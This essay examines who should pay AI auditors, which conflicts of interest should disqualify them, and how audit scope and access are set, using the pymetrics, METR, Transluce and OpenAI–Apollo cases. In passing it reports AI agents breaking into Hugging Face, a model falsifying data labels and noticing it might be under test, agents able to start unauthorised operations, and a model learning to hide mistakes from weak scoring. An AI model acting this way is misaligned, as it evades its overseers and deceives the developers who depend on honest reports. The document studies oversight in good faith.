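The contract that Northeastern University drew up with pymetrics made it likely, but not certain, that the company would pay in full before the team delivered its final report. The last instalment was due within 30 days of the project's end and the final report within 60 days, so a quick team could have reported before the last payment.

Other clauses protected the findings more directly. The company had 30 days to check a proposed publication for trade secrets and patentable inventions, but it had no right to edit the text or otherwise limit its release. If the findings were bad, it could start repairs in that time and have the publication mention the repairs. The university had the final say over the content of all reports. Either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice, which gave the company little power to stop a project that lasted about four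 months. However, the company provided the virtual machine on which the team did all its analysis.

The team kept its test plans secret from pymetrics, but the published work plan had already disclosed one of the main experiments. In that experiment, the team would train models on data from groups made up entirely or almost entirely of one kind of person, such as white men.

### What the pymetrics team found, and what it left out

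Wilson and colleagues received pymetrics' source code and eight of the notebooks its data scientists used to build models. One was a blank template and six came from recent client projects. The last came with the complete data from a finished project, and the researchers spent most of their time on that notebook. The company selected the samples itself, and the researchers say they assumed good faith. They also watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the code they had studied was the code in use.

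The researchers found that the code applied the four-fifths rule as the company described and that the models did not use race or gender as inputs. They tried to get a biased model past the check by corrupting the training data, and failed. Nothing in the code prevented an employee from skipping the check, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. They considered this a reasonable safeguard and concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits of the audit.

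Those limits were considerable. Before starting, the team agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or of the groups it compared, and not to examine combined groups such as Black men or Asian women. It also did not audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use, or assess whether the games predict performance at work, which the researchers, as computer scientists, felt unqualified to judge.

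An obvious criticism of the published article is that four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to a note in the article, the company's staff contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results, and the audit team alone wrote the original report. Readers have to take this division of labour on trust. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which looks at early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, concludes more generally that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

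The limits on scope seem more important. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later analysed about 4.2 million real applications that pymetrics models had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the results satisfied the four-fifths rule, as the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.9. But employers fill one position at a time, and the position-by-position analysis found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6%. Those 82 positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

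This result does not show that the earlier audit was wrong. Wilson's team had studied the check that pymetrics ran before releasing a model, using data from a reference group of past players. Later applicants for a particular job may differ from that group. Wilson's team recognized this risk and was somewhat reassured by the company's later checks on real applicants, but had not audited those checks.

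It also does not show that payment biased the findings. Bommasani and colleagues also depended on pymetrics for their data, under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the research. They reached a less favorable result because they asked a different question and had the records to answer it. A paying company may be more likely to get a narrow scope, but in this case the researchers' expertise and the available time could also explain some of the omissions.

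The choice between measuring totals and measuring individual positions also affects routine inspections. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools, such as BABL AI's audit of pymetrics, *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023). According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance does not address the difference between the two measures. An auditor can therefore follow the guidance and still miss a position where the tool does badly.

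### An inspection nobody ordered: Humantic AI and Crystal

Rhea, Markey and colleagues inspected two other hiring tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, without working with the companies that made them (*An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, 2022). Both tools predict an applicant's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile, and employers can use the scores to rank candidates. Neither company published its training data or explained in any detail how it had tested its claims of accuracy.

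The team, based mostly at New York University, chose a question it could answer from outside. A useful personality test should give the same person roughly the same score each time, whatever the file format. Failing would seriously undermine any claim that a tool measures personality, though passing would not prove that it does.

The researchers recruited 94 graduate students, who supplied résumés and links to their social media profiles in exchange for seeing their own results. The team then changed one irrelevant detail at a time, submitting the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text, with and without a link to LinkedIn, and on different dates. It also compared scores from a person's résumé with those from the same person's LinkedIn profile. The team counted two sets of scores as consistent only if their correlation was at least 0.90, a minimum that specialists in psychological testing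 recommend for decisions about individuals.

Both tools gave substantially different personality profiles depending on whether they read a person's résumé or LinkedIn page. This is an important failure because employers could rank candidates profiled from one source against candidates profiled from the other. Crystal also frequently changed its scores when the same résumé was in a different file format.

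Rhea and colleagues also found that when a résumé contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI stored the connection. When they later submitted résumés that were blank except for one of those email addresses, the system returned the same personality scores as before, along with names, photographs and job histories from LinkedIn. They concluded that neither product could count as a valid test.

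Because the team worked from outside, it had to recruit its own participants, nearly all of them in computing, data science or engineering, and it could not examine whether the companies had trained their models on suitable people. It could show that the scores changed, but often not why. Wilson's team, by contrast, could read the pymetrics code line by line to see whether every model went through the bias check.

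These two cases don't show that paid inspectors are more lenient than uninvited ones, because the products, questions and evidence all differed. Companies that invite inspectors are also more likely to expect a good result. Wilson and colleagues attribute much of their audit's success to pymetrics having already documented practices that outsiders could test. The clearer difference is who set the questions. Rhea's team was free to ask whether the tools measured anything consistently, while the pymetrics audit did not examine how well the games predicted job performance.

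### Should the developer pay?

The argument over who pays has become more pressing as frontier AI inspection becomes a business. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) asks whether inspectors can stay independent when "the cheques are coming straight from the very labs being graded".

There are practical reasons to let the developer pay. It can sign a contract within weeks, while a public body may need a budget, a tender and perhaps a new law. pymetrics and Northeastern agreed to the audit in March 2020, and Wilson's team carried it out that summer. A developer that has agreed to pay for an inspection also has some reason to help it succeed, and Wilson's team got access to code that few outsiders see. The cost also falls on the company that profits from the system.

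The main weakness of having the developer pay is that the developer usually also chooses the inspector. Wilson and his colleagues held university posts and did not need further work from pymetrics. A firm that depends on such contracts has more to lose from an unwelcome finding, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, which could withdraw their accreditation. Such a body would serve some of the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat if it re-examined actual inspections and did not just review the auditors' paperwork.

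In September 2026 Rubio-Licht reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers in the United States. Such a body could collect fees from every developer and assign the inspectors itself, so that no company chose its own. But if the developers controlled the body, they would still be choosing the inspectors together.

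Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, wanted rival companies to test one another's models. Rivals have the expertise and the money, and they would not depend on the inspected company for their next contract. But they might exaggerate one another's faults or quietly agree to overlook them, and few developers would want to show a competitor how their models work.

Government or foundation funding avoids some of these problems but has its own. A government can cut the budget after an embarrassing report, or be lenient with a company whose systems it has bought or whose success it wants. A foundation may have donors with interests in the industry. Neither can get an inspector access to an unwilling company unless a law or contract requires the company to grant it.

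It seems acceptable for a developer to pay for a single, voluntary inspection if the contract is public, the inspector has other income and the report makes clear what the parties agreed to leave out. Regular inspections that regulators or the public rely on need more distance between the inspector and the developer. The developer could still pay a fee fixed in advance, with another body choosing the inspector and having a second team repeat part of the work.

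That would be more expensive. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner air and water. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. If costs rose in proportion to the work, repeating a fifth of a $1 million audit would add about $200,000. The second team would also need the same access as the first.

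## Which conflicts of interest should disqualify an inspector?

Even if a neutral fund pays an inspector's fee, she may own shares in the company, hope to work there or have friends on its staff. Each of these is a conflict of interest, even if it doesn't affect her report. People who write conflict rules therefore look for circumstances that might sway an honest person, or that would make a reasonable reader trust the result less, rather than for proof of bad faith.

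*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a conflict-of-interest test from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR's staff must imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test sensibly gives more weight to the reader's trust than to the inspector's motives, but the staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

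### Shares and donors

Suppose an inspector owns $400,000 of a developer's shares and expects a damaging report to lower their price by 5%. Publishing it would cost her $20,000. If she held shares in a rival, she might gain from the same report. The form of the holding matters as well as the amount, since many people with a pension own a small stake in Google or Microsoft through an index fund. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* excludes such diversified funds from its definition of direct equity. Transluce as an organisation holds no equity in AI developers.

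An inspector's donors may have a stake too. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control, but donors can create a conflict without interfering. If their wealth is mostly in company shares, they can afford to give more when the company prospers, so the inspector's budget partly depends on the success of the companies it inspects.

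METR deals with the same problem by refusing donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It has taken no funding from the companies either, though it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models.

Donors' stakes can also raise doubts about official bodies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that a supposedly independent United Nations panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed.

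### Past and future jobs

A former employee knows how the company works and where to look for trouble, but she may feel loyal to her old colleagues or, after a bad departure, resent them. Some former employees also have legal obligations to the company. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had signed a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, her former employer. OpenAI later told her informally that it would release her from the agreement. She thought it had probably affected her somewhat, mainly because she wanted AI labs to trust her to honor agreements and protect confidential information. She had assumed that the agreement still allowed reasonable, factual criticism.

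A possible future job is usually a more serious conflict than a past one, because the company can still decide whether to offer it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

### Consulting, and inspecting one's own advice

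An inspector who has consulted for a company may hope for another contract, and may have to judge something he helped to make. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of persuasion by AI. OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card, or safety report, for the model GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-authored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

Accountants call the second problem a self-review threat, and a whole organisation can face it. METR prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR continues to support companies developing them. If METR had to judge whether one of these policies was strict enough, it would partly be judging its own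 advice.

The remedy here depends on the question the inspector must answer. METR could still check whether a company had followed its policy, which is a question of fact, but another inspector would be better placed to judge whether the policy was any good.

### Friends, rivals and shared beliefs

Conflict rules often extend no further than an inspector's household. Transluce's minimum rule covers the financial interests of a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant, but not those of a brother, an adult child or a close friend. Such rules need a limit because nobody can declare the finances of everyone they know, but an inspector can more easily declare that a brother works for the company.

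An inspector with ties to a company's rival may judge that company too harshly. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Transluce is a milder case, since it is inspecting OpenAI after a year in which it received about five times as much money from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's.

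Shared beliefs are harder to deal with than shares, which an inspector can sell. An inspector and a company may both think that advanced AI could destroy humanity and that careful companies should therefore be the ones to build it. The inspector may then accept a safety argument that a person without those beliefs would question, or may spend the whole inspection on catastrophic risks and never ask about discrimination. It helps to bring in somebody who disagrees with her. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them publish where their conclusions differ.

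### Hoping for another invitation

METR itself gives some support to Bak-Coleman's argument that the prospect of future access can influence a current evaluation. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. A note in the report says that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way.

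METR let every company leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also objected to redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and had more editorial independence than in its earlier work with companies.

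Readers have only METR's word that the omissions were minor, though they might be harmless, since a careful author would cut an indefensible claim anyway. The option to withdraw silently seems the more serious concession, because a company that disliked where the work was heading could have left without the public knowing it had taken part. METR was already tentatively planning a similar exercise for late 2026, so it would soon need the companies' cooperation again.

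The whole organisation has this conflict, so replacing one team member does not help. Barring inspectors from returning to the same company would remove the hope of another invitation, but it would also waste what they had learned there. It seems better to take the choice of inspector away from the company, as the Gujarat trial did.

### What disclosure, recusal, cooling-off and bars can do

| Remedy | What it does | Where it fails |
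|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: the inspector publishes the conflict | Readers can take it into account, and some people will avoid ties they would have to admit. | The conflict remains, and readers cannot tell how much to discount the findings. |
| Recusal: the person steps aside from some or all of the work | The organisation can carry on without the person who has the conflict. | It does not help if the whole organisation depends on the company. Colleagues may also want to protect the absent person's interests. |
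| Cooling-off: a set time must pass between working for a company and inspecting it, or the reverse | Old loyalties weaken, and a company cannot reward an inspector with an immediate job. | Time does not remove shares or close friendships, or make a person's old work someone else's. |
| Outright bar: the rule forbids the tie | Nobody has to judge how serious the conflict is. | It excludes some honest and competent people, and others may evade it, for instance by giving shares to a relative. |

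Recusal can be partial. According to Bak-Coleman, two American heart associations let experts on their guideline panels who have ties to the maker of a competing drug or device join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned. An AI inspection team could use the same arrangement for a former employee whose knowledge it needs.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR reports that its staff contributed to the standard. The evaluators therefore helped write the rules for their own work. They know better than most people where company pressure is likely to arise, but they had a reason to avoid rules that would exclude them.

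AEF-1 deals with conflicts of interest in three main provisions:

- Section 2.2 concerns control. The company whose system the evaluator examines must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator.
- Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict of interest policy and put it into practice.
- Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Its more specific items include equity that a competitor holds in the evaluator, and whether any of the evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company or its direct competitors.

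Of these, only the rule on control is an outright bar. An evaluator that answers yes to the employment question can still meet section 2.4 by disclosing it. Whether the employee has to leave the team depends on the evaluator's own policy, so two organisations could follow the same standard and reach opposite decisions about the same person.

Transluce wrote its policy to meet section 2.3. At a minimum, it recuses anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. The policy sets no figure for "significant". Under this minimum, someone with Anthropic shares could evaluate OpenAI's systems, and so could someone who left OpenAI last month. Transluce requires staff to report other potential conflicts, and it may recuse them or have others check their work more closely. The policy also applies to board members and to contractors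 whom Transluce employees supervise.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman's November post on the forum's ties to industry, some people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. He responded in December with a second post, which calls the standard full of loopholes. It opens with an invented story about a man who leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation, with money from a charity whose patron also invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a highly paid job there. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

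Section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts. A job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly one, so an honest evaluator who read the whole section would have to report it. But the general duty lets the evaluator decide what is relevant, while a specific question about job offers would require a yes or no answer.

His objection about employment is the strongest. The question in AEF-1 covers people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation, so it misses recent employees, past consultants and people with a job offer. Scientific journals commonly look further back. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

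Two of Bak-Coleman's cases show how differently the general duty can work in practice. For the Anthropic assessment, METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, but readers could still learn about the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites. In the other case, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman writes that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent job at OpenAI. A question about the past four years would probably have revealed it.

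He is also right about rivals, at least on the wording of section 2.2. It forbids control by the company under evaluation, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that inspects Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose any equity OpenAI held in it, but section 2.2 would not prevent the inspection. The forum is stricter in its letter of September 2026, where it holds that embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies". That would rule out control by a rival but probably still permit a small investment without voting power, so it may not settle a case like Goodfire's.

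Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Both gaps matter, but they need different solutions. An evaluator can ask its staff whether a sibling works for the company. It may be unable to find out what a donor owns, especially if the money arrives through a pooled fund, so it could reasonably ask only its largest donors.

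He also criticises the standard for ignoring the large literature on conflicts of interest. AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about one. The length is not a fault in itself, since AEF-1 also covers access and transparency, while a journal only has to decide what to print beside an article. But AEF-1 sets no period for past employment, which suggests that its drafters would have gained from reading the medical rules.

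The forum could easily close most of these gaps. It could extend the employment question to the past four years and to any current job talks, and apply section 2.2 to competitors, but the problem of future access would remain.

### The rules in "Frontier AI Auditing"

Brundage and colleagues propose principles for a future auditing profession, including that auditors should be free from political as well as commercial influence. For example, an auditor who hopes for a government post might be reluctant to criticise a company that ministers favour.

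Their safeguards include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods. Someone who leaves a developer would have to wait before auditing, and an auditor would have to wait before taking a job with a developer. The second wait addresses the job talks that the AEF-1 employment question doesn't cover. If an inspector cannot join the company for, say, two years, an offer made during the inspection is worth much less to her, and the company has less reason to make one.

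The summary of the proposal does not specify how long either period should last. The length matters because six months would hardly weaken a friendship, but five years would keep people out until much of their knowledge of the company's systems was out of date.

The proposal also differs from AEF-1 in who enforces the rules. Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves, whereas the oversight body that Brundage and colleagues want could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Vague rules would be less dangerous under their proposal because an outsider would interpret them.

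Disclosure and waiting periods are not enough for some financial ties. The lead inspector decides what to test and how to word the conclusions, so she should own no direct equity in the inspected company or its close rivals. A junior member who runs a fixed set of tests has less influence over the result, but having her sell her shares would still be simpler.

An inspection firm can also depend too heavily on one client. If one developer pays $1 million of a firm's $3 million annual income, losing that contract might mean dismissing a third of the staff. Everyone at the firm then has a reason to keep the developer happy, even if nobody owns shares in it. Capping the proportion of income from any one client would help, but a new firm with a single large contract would exceed the cap immediately. Such a firm could publish the percentage and have a few years to bring it down.

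No inspector should accept a fee that depends on the result. The forum's letter rules this out, and some organisations already follow this rule. *Independence and Safeguards*, which sets the terms for assessments of clinical systems at UMass Chan Medical School, makes fees independent of favourable findings. An inspector on a fixed fee may still hope for further work, but no longer gains directly from a favourable result, and an honest client loses nothing by the arrangement.

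### The dispute over effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Its donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. In his November post, Bak-Coleman argues that many of the forum's twelve member organisations grew with this money, with a few exceptions such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. He says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three.

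Bak-Coleman's main example of this movement is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University research centre that had funding from effective altruists, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had similar ties to them.

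The evaluators' published policies provide part of an answer. METR receives money from Longview's pooled funds and on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But its supporters also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It believes its independence from company money helps keep its research accurate. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to add that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He replies that he is concerned about the structure and whether the public can trust it, whatever the intentions of the people in it.

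Bak-Coleman's post documents many ties but identifies no finding that they changed. The comparison with oil companies is also imperfect, because a grant from a charity whose donor owns shares in Anthropic is a weaker tie than a payment from Anthropic, particularly if the evaluator has many other donors. But he does not need to prove that a tie changed a finding. If an inspection is meant to reassure people who distrust AI companies, it matters whether those people would regard the inspectors as outsiders.

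Financial interests and beliefs may also bias an evaluator in opposite directions. An evaluator whose donors own AI shares has a reason to play down a danger, while one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may be quick to see signs of it. METR's Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations. This unfavourable finding counts against the suspicion that METR is captive to the companies, but not against the criticism that effective altruists exaggerate such risks.

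A report can exaggerate one risk and overlook another, so the two biases do not cancel out. Evaluators who share a movement's concerns can do good work on the risks they care about, but they should not be the only ones a company admits. If several organisations inspect the same company but share the same donors and hire from the same circle, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

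Few people know how to inspect the most advanced AI systems, and many of them learned how at the companies that build those systems. The cooling-off rule in "Frontier AI Auditing" would apply to its own lead author, Miles Brundage. He led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before starting AVERI, an auditing institute (*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Demand for inspectors will also grow, since an Illinois law will require large developers to commission yearly audits from 2028. Excluding everyone who had ever worked for a developer or owned its shares might leave some inspections to people who could not recognise a serious fault.

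This is a good argument against a lifetime ban on former employees. It is a much weaker argument for letting inspectors hold equity in the company they inspect, because an inspector can sell her shares and keep her knowledge. Selling may be difficult while the company is private and restricts transfers. In that case, she could inspect other companies that are not close rivals, or advise a team without writing its conclusions.

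The shortage is also less severe for some parts of an inspection. Understanding how a model might deceive its testers takes rare expertise, but an experienced auditor, who may come from banking or aviation and have no ties to AI, can check whether staff followed the company's own approval procedure. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when one organisation lacks some of the skills, and the same arrangements could keep people with conflicts of interest away from the questions where those conflicts matter.

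A reasonable rule would disqualify people from an inspection if they currently work for the inspected company or a close rival, own direct equity in either, or are discussing a job with either. It would also bar inspectors from judging their own earlier work, however long ago they did it. Making former employees wait one or two years, with a limited advisory role in the meantime, seems a fair compromise. Donors, distant relatives and an inspector's known beliefs should be handled through disclosure and a mixed team instead of disqualification. An inspection organisation should be ineligible if any frontier developer controls it or if its fee depends on the findings.

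### One candidate under both sets of rules

An evaluation nonprofit wants Joan Tilley, an invented candidate, to lead an inspection of a developer's tests for deceptive behaviour. She left the developer 14 months ago, after helping to write some of those tests, and still owns $400,000 of its shares. Last month a recruiter from the developer rang her, and she agreed to talk again. Her brother works for a rival company, whose employees provide 30% of the nonprofit's income.

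| Fact | AEF-1 | Principles of Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Her former job | She can truthfully answer that she does not work there now. The general duty to disclose should cover the old job. | She passes if the cooling-off period is one year and fails if it is two. |
| Her shares | The nonprofit has to disclose them. Whether she steps aside depends on its own policy. | Disclosure is mandatory. |
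| The recruiter's call | The employment question misses it, but the general duty should cover it. | She could not take the job until a cooling-off period had passed. |
| The tests she wrote | The general duty should cover them. | A waiting period does not solve the problem, because she would still be judging her own work. |
| The rival's employees as donors | The nonprofit should disclose the donations as a potential conflict. | The donations are a financial relationship, so disclosure is mandatory. |
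| Her brother's job | The general duty may cover it, if she thinks it relevant. | It is not obviously a financial relationship of hers, so she might not report it. |

Under AEF-1, Tilley could lead the inspection as long as the nonprofit published a long list of disclosures. If the nonprofit had a policy like Transluce's, her shares would probably keep her off the team. Under Brundage and colleagues' principles, her eligibility would depend mainly on the length of the cooling-off period.

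Tilley could reduce her conflicts of interest by selling the shares, ending the talks with the recruiter and promising in writing not to join the developer for two years. She still should not lead this inspection, because she would have to judge tests that she wrote. She could explain to the team how the tests work and which shortcuts the developers took, while someone else decided whether the tests were adequate. The nonprofit would also have to disclose the donations and her brother's job. Even after Tilley took these steps, the nonprofit might still hope that the developer would invite it back the following year.

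## How are the scope and access fixed, and what if they narrow after work begins?

Once the nonprofit has found someone other than Tilley to lead its inspection, it and the developer still have to agree on what the lead inspector may examine and write this into a scope clause. If the wording is vague, the developer will usually decide what it means.

### What a scope clause should name

Suppose the nonprofit wants to know whether the developer's models learn to deceive people. The table compares vague wording with wording that both sides could apply.

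| Item | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | "The latest model" | Two named models, the date of each stored copy, and the instructions, tools and filters that run with them |
| Stage | "The training process" | All training of both models, and their use by the developer's own staff |
| Questions | "Assess honesty" | Did any part of training reward deception? Would the developer's monitors have noticed it? |
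| People and records | "Relevant staff and documents" | Scoring rules, training logs and internal test results, and interviews with up to 15 engineers whom the inspectors choose |
| Duration | "About three months" | 12 weeks from the day the inspectors' accounts work |
| Exclusions | None stated | Customers' conversations, to protect their privacy |

The clause should cover the tools around the model because, as OpenAI notes in a post on third-party evaluations, performance now depends on the setup as well as the model. A model that fails a task in a plain chat window may succeed once it can run code and keep notes.

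The stage matters because some dangers appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version miss what happens while a company's own staff use a model. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished product could not have caught it.

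A good result from a short inspection can also mean little. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra model, and could read its reasoning for only two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this and the short time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

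Each exclusion needs a stated reason so that readers can judge it. Privacy, for example, is a good reason to leave out customers' conversations but a poor reason to leave out the rules that software uses to score a model's answers.

### Two readings of "the training process"

Companies usually train a large language model in several stages. The model first learns to predict text from a huge collection. The company then trains it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company may repeat some of these steps, abandon a run that goes wrong, and train several models at once.

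An inspector might take "the training process" to mean all of this, including the abandoned runs and the reasons staff gave for changing the scoring rules. But the phrase could also mean only the logs of one model's last reinforcement learning run, and the developer might read it that way.

Suppose the model learned to conceal its mistakes during an early training run on programming tasks, because the scoring software checked only whether its code seemed to work. An inspector who saw only a later run on customer service could truthfully report that she had found nothing that rewarded deception, but many readers would assume her finding covered the whole model.

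The parties can avoid this by putting all training of a named model in scope unless the contract lists an exception. The developer then has to justify each omission, instead of the inspector having to justify each request for records she has never seen.

### What OpenAI announced

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It also said outsiders would assess models during training, but *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company had named no partner and set no access terms.

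The partners and some of the terms were announced later, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. OpenAI gives each assessor some of the internal resources that its own researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs. These can include source code, data, monitoring systems, checkpoints (stored copies of a model from different points in its training) and discussions with staff.

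| Assessor | Subject | Published scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, examining four claims in two stages |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the models' internal workings | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors. |
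| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs and safety documents |

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, since the project's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make the models safer, but people should not treat it as an inspection on the public's behalf.

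METR's scope is narrow but fairly clear. Within the chosen run, it sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and the monitors' records. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and readers of the eventual report will know it covers one run.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Apollo has a list of pre-approved employees and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell inspectors what they are missing, which is hard to arrange if the company chooses the interviewees in advance.

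OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because he thought OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but judged that it did not keep Altman's promise.

### Apollo's complaint and OpenAI's reply

Apollo's team is to examine four claims:

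- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints, both released and unreleased. It also promised relevant training data, test results, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. Researchers would explain the context, and Apollo would get the computing power to run its own tests.

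In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the company's decision while the two sides were still talking.

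In a memo, Nightingale sided with Apollo, judging the access on offer to be less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the four claims. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo had therefore accepted less than it wanted, and it objected when it thought OpenAI was offering even less.

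If Meinke is right about the full scope, Apollo cannot do the job OpenAI announced. Records from one part of one model's training might support the claim about training, but only for that part. They would not cover how OpenAI's staff later used the model, so Apollo could not check whether the model had misbehaved during that use.

Chen's reply suggests another explanation, that OpenAI meant to start with limited access and add more later. The assessment does have two stages, and OpenAI's published list covers the first. Apollo also plans a separate report on training incentives, so it would be reasonable to begin with training. If so, Meinke mistook the initial offer for the whole arrangement.

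The two men may be talking about different things, since Meinke referred to the full scope and Chen to the initial access. But the published list supports Apollo's account even for the first stage. It refers to models in the plural and includes test results and monitoring systems as well as training data, which is hard to reconcile with a scope limited to one part of one model's training.

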